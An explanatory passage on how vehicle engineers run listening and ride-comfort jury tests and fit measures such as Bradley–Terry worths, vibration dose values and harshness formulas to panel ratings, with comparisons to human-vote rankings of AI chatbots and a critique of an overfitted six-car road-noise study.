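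How many jurors a test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If 20 jurors split 12 to 8 between two cars, the result means very little, because tossing coins would give a split at least that uneven half the time. With 100 jurors, a split of 60 to 40 or wider would come up by chance only about 6 percent of the time. *Identification and Characterization of Powertrain Sound Quality Attributes*, a Ford study by Otto and Feng, used at least 100 people for each class of vehicle. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives 20 to 100 as the usual range for listening tests of telephone equipment.

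Jurors need some practice before their answers count. Someone who gives the first engine 10 out of 10 for power cannot score the second higher if it sounds more powerful, so it helps to play the extremes beforehand. Jurors also need the same written instructions and a definition of the quality they are rating, because "sporty" could mean that a car sounds fast or that it sounds loud. The engineer labels the recordings with letters to keep brand loyalty out of the results.

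A moderately sharp sound may seem mild after a very sharp one, so each juror should hear the sounds in a different random order. In a paired test, it is best to play each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues also used both orders with their LLM judges.

The guides disagree about how long a session should last to avoid fatigue. Salford recommends 20 to 30 minutes at most, Siemens allows 40, and NTIA describes sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with breaks between them. Attention seems to affect jurors' answers. Jamali, Generosi and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Expression Recognition for Measuring Jurors’ Attention in Acoustic Jury Tests*, filmed people judging car interior noise and used software to estimate their emotions and attention. Jurors' choices matched their facial expressions more closely when the analysis included only attentive jurors. The study doesn't establish whether 30 or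 40 minutes is the right limit, and reading emotions from faces is itself uncertain.

### Ranking, rating and comparing

The quickest test is a ranking, in which jurors put the sounds in order. The second part of HEAD acoustics' *Performing Jury Tests* (2022) says most people can do this reliably with up to six sounds. A ranking doesn't show how much better one sound is than the next, so the top two might be nearly equal or very far apart.

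A rating scale can show how far apart sounds are. Jurors hear one sound at a time and choose, for example, "not", "slightly", "fairly", "quite" or "very" annoying. If the steps feel equally large, the engineer can number them 1 to 5 and correlate the ratings with a measurement. But people use scales differently. One juror may give three cars 3, 4 and 5 out of ten while another gives them 7, 8 and 9. Engineers usually correct for this by subtracting each juror's average and dividing by that juror's standard deviation, which turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This also erases a real difference if the first juror dislikes all three cars. *A Standardized Scale for the Assessment of Car Interior Sound Quality* (Bisping, Giehl and Vogt, 1997) instead uses a fixed scale for pleasantness, power, brightness and impulsiveness, designed so that engineers can compare the ratings of different sounds directly.

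A semantic differential uses several scales, each running between opposites such as "weak" and "powerful". It can help explain why people dislike a sound, but only if the words suit the product. *Methodology for Sound Quality Analysis of Motors for Automotive Interior Parts* describes asking 100 students to pick the adjectives that fitted from a list of 132 while they operated power seats. Poorly chosen scales add little. In Salford's washing-machine test, ratings for "robust" and "high quality" correlated at 0.964, so one of the two would have been enough. A scale for how well listeners could tell from the sound what the machine was doing didn't distinguish between the machines at all.

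In a paired comparison, jurors hear two sounds and choose one. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, note that this is generally more sensitive and less noisy than direct rating, since jurors don't need to interpret a scale the same way. But the number of pairs grows quickly, because n sounds make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six cars make 15 pairs and twenty make 190, which would take over 47 minutes at 15 seconds a pair, even if each pair plays in only one order. Paired comparisons also can't show whether any of the sounds is good, because one car can rank first even if they all sound bad. And they may exaggerate small differences, since drivers don't normally hear two cars five seconds apart.

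The engineer also has to decide whether to offer a "no preference" option. HEAD acoustics points out that unsure jurors may overuse it, but that without it they have to invent a preference. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes a test that includes the option and calculates decisiveness, the share of answers that pick a side. This distinguishes two cases that could both give 50 to 50 in a forced choice. If 100 people split 50 to 50 with the option available, decisiveness is 1 and they really disagree. If 10 choose each side and 80 have no preference, decisiveness is 0.2 and most of them probably hear nothing worth choosing between.

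### The Bradley–Terry model

Paired votes only record wins and losses, but a statistical model can turn them into a scale with distances. The Bradley–Terry model, which acousticians often call Bradley–Terry–Luce, gives each sound a positive number w, its worth, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Suppose 30 jurors compare three cars and prefer A to B by 20 to 10, B to C by 20 to 10, and A to C by 24 to 6. Worths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) is 20/30, 2/(2 + 1) is 20/30 and 4/(4 + 1) is 24/30. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

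Real votes rarely fit so neatly. The software then looks for the worths that make the observed votes most probable, which means making this sum as large as possible:

Σ n_ij ln[w_i / (w_i + w_j)]

Here n_ij is the number of times i beat j. For the votes on A and B alone, equal worths give 30 × ln(1/2), or −20.8, while worths in the ratio 2 to 1 give 20 × ln(2/3) + 10 × ln(1/3), or −19.1. The second value is higher, so the 2 to 1 ratio fits the votes better.

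The jurors' choices can also show that the model is wrong. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 4 to 1. If the jurors had split evenly on A and C, no set of worths would have come close to fitting all three results. Ellermeier et al. (2004), in *BTL-scaling the unpleasantness of sounds*, count being able to test the model as an advantage over asking people for numbers, because researchers who do that typically don't check whether the numbers form a consistent scale.

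AI leaderboards that rank models by people's votes usually put the worths on a logarithmic scale, with a rating R = 400 log₁₀ w plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

If one model is rated 100 points above another, its worth is 10^0.25, or 1.78, times the other's, so its expected share of the votes is 1.78/2.78, or 64 percent.

| Gap in rating | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
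|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

On this scale, car A would be 120 points ahead of car B. The constant is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,400 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. A model with a 100-point lead still loses about one vote in three.

It is easy to read too much into worths, as a recent car-audio test shows. In *Evaluation of Headrest-Integrated Loudspeakers for Enhanced Spatial Audio Immersion in Automotive Cabins*, Wolters, Giralt and colleagues (2026) had 19 listeners compare three loudspeaker systems in a Volvo, using six pieces of music. The full cabin system with extra speakers in the headrest came first, with 41.1 percent of the total worth. If the other two systems split the rest equally, it would win about 58 percent of its votes against either. Wolters and colleagues, who work for Dolby, write that listeners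 clearly preferred this system. But by their own significance test, if listeners had tossed coins to choose between it and the same cabin system without headrest speakers, a lead as big as the one observed would occur 16 percent of the time. The test also treats the 114 votes on each pair as independent, although they came from 19 people voting six times each, so the evidence is probably even weaker.

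### Circular triads

If a juror prefers A to B and B to C, then A should also beat C. When the juror picks C instead, the three choices form a circular triad. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) gives formulas for counting these triads and turning the count into a coefficient of consistency. With n sounds, where sound i wins p_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

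c = n(n² − 1)/24 − ½ Σ (p_i − (n − 1)/2)²

and, when n is even, the coefficient is

ζ = 1 − 24c / (n³ − 4n)

For six sounds, n³ − 4n is 192, so ζ = 1 − c/8. Six sounds form 20 triads, of which at most 8 can be circular. If a juror's choices give the six sounds 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the first term of c is 8.75. The squared differences from the mean of 2.5 wins add up to 15.5, and half of that is 7.75. The juror therefore has 8.75 − 7.75 = 1 circular triad, and ζ is 0.875.

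Random answers to the three pairs in a triad are circular a quarter of the time, so a juror who guesses throughout will average 5 circular triads out of 20 and a coefficient of 0.375, not 0. *Value Propositions of Public Adult Hearing Rehabilitation in Denmark* accepted respondents with up to 30 percent of the maximum number of circular triads, a limit it describes as arbitrary. With six sounds, that limit would allow two circular triads. Of the 32,768 ways to answer 15 pairs, 3,920 produce two or fewer, so about one guesser in eight would pass. The Danish study also tested whether each respondent did better than chance, which is a sounder criterion. Playing some pairs twice provides a further check.

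Jurors can produce circular triads for reasons other than carelessness. The fourth part of HEAD acoustics' *Performing jury tests* (2022) suggests that if several do, the task may be too hard, the instructions unclear or the sounds too similar. Jurors may also be using more than one criterion. They could prefer A to B because it is quieter, B to C because it rattles less, and C to A because its hum is lower. If all the jurors make these same choices, they agree with one another even though each is inconsistent, and excluding them would discard a real finding.

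Siemens therefore also measures concordance, or how closely a juror agrees with the rest. It advises engineers to consider excluding people who score low on both measures, but to investigate consistent jurors who disagree with the rest, since they may belong to a different group of customers. Parizet and colleagues started their main experiment with fifteen listeners and removed two for circular triads. Their results seem robust in one respect, because preferences among three of the cars had been very similar in an earlier test with different listeners. Researchers who exclude jurors, as those in the 2024 road-noise study did, should say how many and why, because it's easy to improve a correlation by removing the jurors who weaken it.

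### Panels for AI outputs

The largest panels for language models consist of volunteers who vote on pairs of answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a user types a request and two unnamed models answer it. The user votes for one of them, declares a tie or rejects both, and only then learns which models they were. The names are hidden for the same reason that cars are labelled with letters. The operators then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

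The consistency checks used on a listening jury don't carry over, though, because each user brings different requests and might vote only once. Someone can prefer model A to B for a poem, B to C for a spreadsheet formula and C to A for medical advice without being inconsistent. Operators have to use other checks, such as discarding votes where a model revealed its name or looking for accounts with unusual voting patterns. The latter is a form of concordance check, so it can catch people trying to rig the ranking, but it could also catch people with uncommon tastes.

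A paid panel gives the researcher more control. The researcher can offer a "no difference" option; *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* did so and reported decisiveness of 59 percent. The researcher can also show the same pair twice, swap the answers' positions, or include an answer with a known mistake to see who notices.

Expert reviewers, such as Raina and colleagues' law students, often use a rubric, a list of criteria they mark separately. Like a semantic differential, a rubric can show where an answer falls short, for example when it scores low on accuracy but high on clarity. With either method, reviewers may use the scale differently or let their overall impression affect every mark. Expert time is expensive, so these panels tend to be small, while a public site can collect millions of votes.

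### Taking style out of the votes

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In 2024 Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment for this, called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry equation. If β is the natural logarithm of a model's worth, the ordinary model says that the log-odds of i beating j are β_i − β_j. With style control they become

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β_i − β_j + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

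where x₁ is the difference in length between the two answers, and the other x terms are differences in formatting, such as the number of headings, list items and bold passages. The fit estimates the γ coefficients, which are the same for all models, together with the β values.

In an invented example, model A wins 64 percent of its votes against model B, a lead of 100 points. A's log-odds of winning are ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.575. A's answers average 400 words and B's average 200. If x₁ is the difference in length divided by the total, it is 200/600, or 0.33. If the fit gives γ₁ a value of 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.275 corresponds to a lead of 48 points, so A would win 57 percent of the votes if the answers were equally long.

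The calculation depends on variation in the length of each model's answers. Sometimes A's answer is shorter than B's, and if A wins less often in those cases, the fit attributes the change to length. If every A answer were twice as long as B's, votes between those two models could not separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and the estimate would depend only on votes involving other models.

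The case for style control is that a developer can easily train a model to write more and use more bullet points, which may raise its rating even if its answers are no more accurate or insightful. A company that plans to impose its own format will also want to know how models rate with the effects of style removed.

But some differences in style are also differences in quality. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the other one missed. The fit shows only that longer answers win more often, not whether voters liked the extra length or what the extra words contained, so the adjustment may lower a model's rating for being thorough. The unadjusted rating is probably more relevant to a company choosing a chat assistant whose answers will reach customers unchanged.

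Sound engineers face the same choice with loudness. Salford advises keeping the products' natural levels, because loudness is a large part of what people perceive. Siemens and HEAD acoustics suggest equalising loudness when the jury should attend to something else, since otherwise a much quieter car will probably seem the most luxurious whatever else it sounds like. Engineers can test the effect of level directly by turning a recording down and playing it again, as Callow did. This is a big advantage over style control, which estimates how people would have voted on answers of equal length that nobody wrote.

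Equalising a measurement also doesn't necessarily equalise what people perceive. Wolters and colleagues matched their three systems to within 0.5 dB on a standard loudness measure, but listeners still heard a difference in loudness between the plain cabin system and each of the headrest systems. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Similarly, style control could miss differences in how confident or friendly two answers sound when they have the same number of words and headings.

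### Customers or experts

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use customers or trained listeners. Field (1989), in *Conducting Sound Quality Evaluations in Automobiles*, argued that the people judging a car's audio system should resemble its buyers and need not be experienced audiophiles. Otto and Feng likewise recruited owners of each class of vehicle. One reason to use customers, given in Fiebig's *Influence of context effects on sound quality assessments*, is that people judge quality by comparing what they hear with what they expect, so a roar that pleases a sports-car owner may sound like a fault to someone else.

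Experts notice and describe small differences better than non-experts do. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) advised in 1997 that expert listeners become more important as the systems under test get better. Its later general advice on sound quality, ITU (2003), set a normal minimum of ten experts or twenty non-experts. But expert profiling takes a lot of time and money, so *A method for perceptual evaluation of products by naive subjects* (2010) proposed simple paired comparisons for diesel engine sounds and tried them on 30 untrained people as well as a carmaker's expert panel.

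If experts and customers preferred the same things, a few experts could stand in for many customers. Olive (2009) reported that trained and untrained listeners at the loudspeaker company Harman had shown no apparent difference in preference, so that Harman could generalise from one group to the other. Studies of car sound suggest that experts and customers may differ. In Parizet and colleagues' study, most of the listeners whose annoyance depended less on loudness were noise, vibration and harshness (NVH) staff. In Wolters and colleagues' test, the three listeners who preferred the plain cabin system were all engineers on automotive projects. They cared most about natural tone, while the panel as a whole cared most about clarity. These are very small groups, but the University of Salford also warns that designers and customers differ in their preferences. Harman's listening training may be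 quite different from years of tuning cars.

It therefore makes sense to use experts to find out how two sounds differ and customers to find out which one they prefer. This division is harder to keep with AI outputs, because customers often can't judge what matters to them, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable. Experts are also an imperfect reference. Software maintainers, for example, judge even human-written code inconsistently.

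### What an average hides

If half the jurors give a car 9 out of 10 and half give it 3, its average is 6, the same as a car that every juror rates 6. A manufacturer might want to sell the first car to enthusiasts and the second to everyone. HEAD acoustics recommends plotting the ratings before averaging them, and splitting the jurors into groups if the plot has two peaks.

The groups may prefer opposite things. In *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017), listeners judged how human a set of sounds seemed. One group found changes in volume or pitch distracting and ranked a sound with neither as the most human, whereas musically sophisticated listeners tended to hear such changes as human. Wolters and colleagues mapped each listener's preferences and found that the panel's average fell in a part of the map with no listeners, so it didn't closely describe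 any of them.

Pooled votes can hide disagreement even when every juror is consistent. Suppose three jurors rank three cars A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. No juror's ranking contains a circular triad, yet two of the three jurors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three cars the same worth, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

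Agreement doesn't guarantee that a panel is right about facts, either. Suppose fifty people compare two answers about the dose of a medicine. One is well organised and cites several sources but gives twice the safe dose, and the other is correct but terse. If all fifty choose the first, and choose it again a week later, their consistency and concordance are perfect. Adding more voters who trust an answer for its references, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* did, would only make the wrong result look more certain. Style control might shrink the first answer's lead, but its equation has no term for the dose. Someone has to look up the dose to catch the error, usually a pharmacist or a reviewer whose rubric requires it.

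## How do vehicle engineers build and test a measure of harshness?

Vehicle engineers treat a panel's harshness ratings as the correct answer, because passengers can't be wrong about whether a car feels harsh to them, and look for a calculation that reproduces those ratings. They choose vehicles and roads, record sound and acceleration, collect ratings, compute candidate measures, and fit a formula that predicts the ratings from one or more of the measures. Then they test the formula on vehicles that weren't used to fit it. This test is easy to leave out because it requires new vehicles and more ratings, but without it nobody knows whether the formula can predict new ratings or only describes the ones it was fitted to.

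Carmakers keep much of this know-how confidential. In *Ride analysis tools for passenger cars* (2023), Guastadisegni, De Pinto and colleagues reviewed the published methods and filled some of the gaps from their own experience, mostly at the sports-car maker McLaren.

### Vehicles, roads and ratings

The choice of road largely determines what people feel. Guastadisegni and colleagues distinguish primary ride, the slow heaving, pitching and rolling of the body at about 0.5 to 5 Hz, from secondary ride, the choppiness and shaking at about 5 to 25 Hz. Long bumps produce primary ride. For sharper impacts, engineers drive over short bumps, paving blocks or a cleat (a straight bar fixed across a flat road). Accelerometers on the seat, floor and steering wheel record the motion where it reaches people, and others on the suspension record the wheels' motion.

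Drivers then rate the car on the same manoeuvres, usually on SAE International's scale from 1 to 10, where 5 is borderline. They start with a baseline car to keep their ratings consistent. They also rate specific things, such as how hard a large bump hits or how quickly the motion dies away afterwards. A general comfort score is much harder to connect to any one measurement.

Rating real drives has the same drawbacks that lead sound engineers to use recordings, and *Theory Behind a Novel Method for the Quantification of Subjective Ride Comfort* (2025) adds that a company can build only a few variants. Simulators avoid some of these problems. In *Study of sound and cabin touchpoint contributions to subjective perception*, Jayakumar, Joodi and Geissler set out to rank how much the floor, steering wheel, seat and sound each contribute to people's impression of a cleat impact, a ranking that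 is nearly impossible to make in a moving car.

Simulators also make it easy to collect many ratings of very few vehicles. In *Vibration Quality and Ride Comfort Investigation with Transient Excitation*, an expert jury ranked 36 cleat impacts from best to worst, but all 36 came from four production cars at various speeds and tyre pressures. A formula fitted to that ranking might fail on a fifth car even if it works well at a new speed.

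### Weighted acceleration

The usual starting point for measuring vibration is ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), better known as ISO 2631-1. It works much like A-weighting. A filter reduces the frequencies that people feel less, and the remaining signal is averaged into one number:

a_w = √[ (1/T) ∫ a_w(t)² dt ], from t = 0 to T

Here a_w(t) is the filtered acceleration at time t, in metres per second squared (m/s²), and T is the length of the recording in seconds. Squaring makes upward and downward motion count equally, and taking the square root restores the original units. The result is the root-mean-square (r.m.s.) acceleration. To measure motion through the seat, engineers place the sensor between the cushion and the person's sitting bones, because the cushion changes the vibration before it reaches the person.

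The filter depends on the direction. People are most sensitive to vertical shaking at around 5 Hz and to horizontal shaking at 1 to 2 Hz, so the standard has one filter for vertical seat motion (W_k) and another for horizontal (W_d). At 10 Hz, W_k multiplies acceleration by 0.99 and W_d by only 0.20. The engineer can then combine the fore-and-aft (x), sideways (y) and vertical (z) results:

a_v = √( k_x² a_wx² + k_y² a_wy² + k_z² a_wz² )

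For comfort, each k is normally 1 at the seat surface. If the engineer can't measure vibration at the backrest, they raise the horizontal factors to 1.4 to compensate.

Suppose a seat shakes at 10 Hz with an r.m.s. acceleration of 0.5 m/s² vertically and the same fore and aft. After filtering, the vertical part is 0.494 m/s² and the fore-and-aft part is 0.101 m/s², so the total is √(0.494² + 0.101²), or 0.504 m/s². Eliminating the fore-and-aft shaking would reduce the total by only 2 percent. That's fine if passengers barely notice the difference, but filtering doesn't measure whether they do.

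### Measures for a single impact

An average over time can also understate harshness, because a tyre's impact with an expansion joint lasts only a fraction of a second. ISO acknowledges that several laboratories have found that r.m.s. acceleration underestimates vibration with large peaks. It suggests checking the crest factor, which is the highest peak in the filtered signal divided by its r.m.s. value. The r.m.s. method is normally sufficient up to a crest factor of 9, but ISO warns that even below that limit, occasional shocks can cause more discomfort than the r.m.s. value indicates.

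The main alternatives are:

- Peak-to-peak acceleration, the highest value minus the lowest.
- Running r.m.s., which averages over a short window, such as one second, that moves along the recording. The highest value it reaches is the maximum transient vibration value.
- The vibration dose value, VDV = [ ∫ a_w(t)⁴ dt ]^(1/4). The fourth power makes strong moments count for much more than they do in an r.m.s. average.

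A simplified minute of driving shows how much they differ. The filtered acceleration alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 m/s², with one added 0.2-second jolt in which it alternates between +3 and −3 m/s².

| Measure | Without the jolt | With the jolt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.m.s. over the minute | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.2 times |
| Vibration dose value | 0.83 | 2.02 | 2.4 times |
| Highest one-second running r.m.s. | 0.30 | 1.37 | 4.6 times |
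| Peak-to-peak | 0.6 | 6.0 | 10 times |

With the jolt, the crest factor is 3/0.346, or 8.7, so the r.m.s. method would count as normally sufficient even though the jolt is ten times as strong as the vibration around it. If the engineer had recorded two minutes instead of one, the extra smooth driving would have lowered the r.m.s. value and raised the crest factor to 9.3. ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2010), an amendment to the standard, notes that crest factors can depend on recording length even on a uniformly rough road, because a longer recording has more chances to catch a large peak. Guastadisegni and colleagues use a stricter crest factor limit of 6.

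We can't tell from this arithmetic whether passengers find the minute with the jolt 1.2 times as uncomfortable, ten times as uncomfortable, or something in between. In one study that Guastadisegni and colleagues describe, people rated the impact harshness of several cars driven over a speed bump at 30 km/h. The peak-to-peak fore-and-aft acceleration of the front seat rail accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in their ratings. A peak measure probably did well there because each test consisted of one bump.

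### Comparing measures with ratings

Engineers have many candidate measures and must find out which one follows jury ratings best. Norsworthy (1985), in *The Correlation of Objective Ride Measures to Subjective Jury Evaluations*, compared twelve measures with jury ratings in 56 ride tests of heavy trucks whose cabs sit above the engine. All twelve used the cab's vertical and fore-and-aft acceleration. R.m.s. fore-and-aft acceleration with no frequency weighting did only slightly worse than the best measure. Correlations were significantly lower for measures containing the same acceleration with the ISO weighting of the time, and for those containing fore-and-aft absorbed power, an estimate of how much vibration energy the body takes in. The vertical measures showed no significant correlation, whether unweighted, ISO-weighted or based on absorbed power.

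The horizontal filter is a plausible cause. It removes most fore-and-aft shaking at around 10 Hz, and if the jurors disliked that shaking, it also removes much of what they were rating. The vertical result is more surprising, though truck drivers may still dislike being bounced. A tall cab swings back and forth when the truck pitches, and if the test rides differed more in this swinging than in vertical motion, the ratings would mostly follow the fore-and-aft figures.

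Simple r.m.s. acceleration also did well in an older study, *The Prediction of Passenger Riding Comfort From Acceleration Data*, in which panels drawn from 78 passengers rated rides on 18 sections of road. The researchers tried weightings based on absorbed power, ISO's standard and a specification for air-cushion trains, but unweighted acceleration at the floor or the seat already had an excellent correlation with the ratings.

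A laboratory study from 2010 found more support for the ISO filters, but not for the way the standard balances directions. Twenty-two people sat on a shaking seat and judged 30 vibrations derived from recordings of a car, a truck, a train and two work machines. The filters improved the correlation with average discomfort in most versions of the calculation. When the researchers counted the three directions at the seat equally, the squared correlation was 0.62. It rose to 0.95 when they multiplied fore-and-aft acceleration by 2.7 and sideways acceleration by 1.8.

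They had picked those two multipliers from 1.7 billion combinations, using the same people and vibrations, so 0.95 is probably too high. But many similar combinations did nearly as well, and Norsworthy's results also suggest that the standard gives fore-and-aft motion too little weight. The evidence for a larger multiplier is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly 2.7.

Picking the best of several measures is risky because the winner may have come out ahead by chance. Strong (1985), in *Statistical Methods for Evaluating Truck Ride Quality Measures*, studied this risk for the same type of truck. Jurors' ratings of a ride had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the average of ten jurors would still have a standard error of about 0.4. Strong then used computer simulation to find how often an engineer who compares measures by their correlation with such ratings will choose the wrong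 one.

A test of only a few vehicles can favor the worse of two measures. Suppose that across all vehicles one measure correlates with ratings at 0.9 and another at 0.8, and that their errors are independent. By a rough calculation, the worse measure would come out ahead about 32 percent of the time in a test of six vehicles, but only about 3 percent of the time with 56 tests. In practice the two measures' errors usually overlap, which makes mistakes less likely, but six vehicles are still very few for choosing between measures this close.

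Engineers can also use a different measure for each complaint. Ghanwat, Gosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Ride and Comfort Measurements*, note that ratings and measurements often contradict each other, which leaves engineers unsure what to change. They calculated a separate index for bounce, pitch, choppiness and other attributes, each from the frequencies relevant to it, and reached a correlation of 85 to 90 percent. They recorded for long enough that isolated jolts would have little or no influence, so their indices complement a measure of impacts but can't replace one. Choosing a frequency range for each attribute also makes it easier to fit the ratings engineers already have, so it is best to choose the ranges before seeing any ratings.

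### From a measure to a predicted rating

Once a measure correlates well with the ratings, engineers usually fit a straight line, rating = a + b × measure. They choose a and b to minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings. For the five invented cars with a correlation of −0.9, the line is rating = 67.2 − 0.9 × level. It predicts 4.2 for car E, at 70 dB(A), and the panel gave it 4.

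But car E helped determine the line. If the engineer leaves it out and fits the line to the other four cars, the line predicts 4.5 for car E, and the error grows from 0.2 to 0.5. Repeating this with each car left out in turn gives a more realistic estimate of how well the formula will work on new cars, although the estimate may not hold for types of car that weren't in the test.

Ushijima and Kumakawa (1995), in *Objective Harshness Evaluation*, developed a method for estimating a car's harshness rating directly from measurements. They found that the estimates correlated well with test drivers' ratings, and they considered the method practical enough for use.

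When a method outputs a rating, the size of its errors matters as much as the correlation. If drivers give three cars 5, 6 and 7 and a method gives them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, but a company that requires at least a 7 would approve two cars that its drivers rated below 7. The ratings also came from test drivers, whose preferences may differ from those of customers.

A formula can use several measures, each with its own coefficient. HEAD acoustics' *Creating metrics* (2023) uses an invented example about twelve hair dryers to explain how to choose them. Loudness and sharpness, a measure of high-frequency content, together give an R² of 0.88. The engineer considers adding either a speech intelligibility index, which correlates with the ratings at −0.83, or tonality, which correlates at only 0.45. Tonality is the better choice because it correlates more strongly with the errors that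 remain, while speech intelligibility mostly repeats information already provided by loudness.

Adding tonality raises R² to 0.90, only slightly above the value of about 0.89 expected from adding a column of random numbers with twelve hair dryers. HEAD acoustics therefore advises engineers to use only a few measures, each with a plausible connection to the sound, and to set aside a random selection of the rated sounds for checking the formula.

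Engineers should hold back whole vehicles to test the formula, rather than a random selection of impacts. If an engineer splits 36 impacts from four cars at random, all four cars will almost certainly be in both halves, and the test will show only that the formula works for more impacts from the same cars.

### Impact harshness in cars and trucks

Blommer and colleagues ran this kind of check to see whether an existing measure of impact harshness, designed for cars, also worked for light trucks and SUVs.

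When a car crosses an expansion joint, the front wheels hit it first and the rear wheels follow. With 2.7 metres between the axles and a speed of 40 km/h, the two impacts are about a quarter of a second apart. The measure first passes the sound through a filter that removes most of what lies above 1 kHz, leaving the low thump. It then takes the peak loudness of each impact and combines the two:

harshness = w_F × N_front + w_R × N_rear

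N_front and N_rear are the two peaks, and w_F and w_R are fixed weights.

Blommer and colleagues had listeners evaluate the impact harshness of several trucks and SUVs. For most of the vehicles, the measure correlated well with the listeners' preferences. To fit all of them, the measure needed an additional dimension, which the researchers called "Loose/Tight".

The words suggest the difference between a vehicle that takes a bump with one solid thud and one that seems to rattle or shudder afterwards. Two trucks could both have front and rear peaks of 30 and 20 sones, but one might go quiet immediately while the other's body quivers for half a second. The measure would give both the same score because it uses only the two peaks. Developers testing only cars could easily have missed this if none of the cars sounded especially loose.

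Blommer and colleagues looked at which vehicles the measure got wrong and what those vehicles had in common, and found that it left out how loose a truck sounded. If they had looked at just the correlation across all the vehicles, they might have concluded only that the measure was a little less accurate for trucks. They had no way to calculate looseness, which only listeners could judge, and concluded that someone would have to develop one.

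An explanation found this way also needs testing on more vehicles, because it's easy to think of a quality that a few misfits share. This one has some indirect support. In the speed-bump study that Guastadisegni and colleagues describe, people rated the impact and the shaking after it separately, and the two ratings followed different measurements. The rating of the after-shake tracked the vertical acceleration of the front suspension. The listeners' idea of looseness may not be the same as after-shake, but people evidently can attend to what happens after the peak.

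### Seven measures and six cars

The 2024 road-noise study in which sound level explained little of the jury's ratings followed most of the usual procedure. The researchers let six cars of different makes coast on smooth and rough roads with any combustion engine switched off. From each recording they used the roughly three seconds in which the car slowed from 80 to 70 km/h. Fifty people heard the recordings over headphones, compared them in pairs and rated them from 1 to 10 for comfort and satisfaction.

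The sound level in dB(A) had an R² of only 0.312. The researchers then combined several measures into two new formulas, which had R² values of 0.972 for comfort and 0.999 for satisfaction. Car 5 shows why they thought level wasn't enough. It measured 74.1 dB(A), close to the average of 73.8, but had the lowest comfort rating, 5.34, compared with 6.71 for the best car.

The researchers excluded four of the fifty jurors because their consistency in the paired test was below 60 percent. The paper bases consistency on the share of circular triads, but fifteen different pairs means six sounds, and with six sounds at most 8 of the 20 triads can be circular. The share of consistent triads therefore cannot fall below 60 percent, so this measure could not have excluded anyone. The researchers may have used the coefficient ζ instead. The limit would then exclude anyone with four or more circular triads,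 and about one in five people guessing at random would still pass. Whichever rule they used, they reported the exclusions, and leaving out four people in fifty is unlikely to account for such a large improvement in R².

The small number of cars is a much bigger problem. A formula with as many adjustable numbers as data points can match any ratings, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The regression drew on seven measures: loudness, sharpness, two versions of the articulation index (which indicates how well people can follow speech over the noise), and three others. With a constant, that makes eight adjustable numbers for six cars. Five measures and a constant would have been enough to fit the ratings perfectly, even if the measures had nothing to do with sound.

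Measures that have nothing to do with the ratings produce an average R² of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of measures and n the number of data points, up to a maximum of 1:

| Data points | Unrelated measures | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 or more | 1.00 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.07 |

The study reports one average rating per car, so the regression probably had six data points, or twelve if it treated the smooth and rough roads separately. With seven measures and six data points, a regression can fit the data perfectly, giving an R² of exactly 1. The R² for comfort was 0.972, which suggests that this formula used fewer measures or more data points. Even with twelve points, an R² close to 1 would be weak evidence that the formulas work on other cars.

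Having fifty jurors doesn't help with this. More jurors make each car's average rating more precise, but they all heard the same six cars, and a formula based on measurements gives only one prediction per recording. The researchers had also chosen the seven measures because they correlated significantly with these same ratings. With six cars, a correlation must be at least 0.81 to be significant, and the more measures researchers try, the more will reach that level by chance.

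The low R² for sound level is uncertain for the same reason. An R² of 0.312 corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, ignoring its sign. With six cars, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.94, which includes the correlation of 0.87 that Callow found for dB(A) decades earlier. The study is therefore consistent with sound level being either a nearly useless predictor or a fairly good one.

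The individual scores printed at the end of the paper don't match its comparison between car 5 and the other cars, which otherwise looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on a regression. In the table of scores, car 5 has the highest average for comfort, about 7.8, while car 1, which the text calls the most comfortable, averages about 5.3. Excluding four jurors couldn't reverse that order, and swapped column labels wouldn't explain it, since the highest average in the text is 6.71. The table also contains four groups of jurors whose scores are identical to two decimal places on all twelve ratings, so its fifty rows include only 44 distinct sets of scores. The table may be faulty and the averages in the text correct, but the claim that people disliked a car with an ordinary sound level needs confirmation from a new panel.

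The paper's conclusion describes the formulas as validated across various vehicles, but its results cover only the six that the researchers used to build them. A test on new vehicles would have been far better evidence than a high R² on those six. In *Development of sound quality indices for vehicle acoustic comfort*, a study of engine noise, Yildiz, Özkan and Yildiz (2025) also started with six vehicles and fifty jurors, who listened to cars accelerating at full throttle in third gear. Yildiz and colleagues then tested their formula on nine other vehicles and report that it worked on those too.

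### Electric cars

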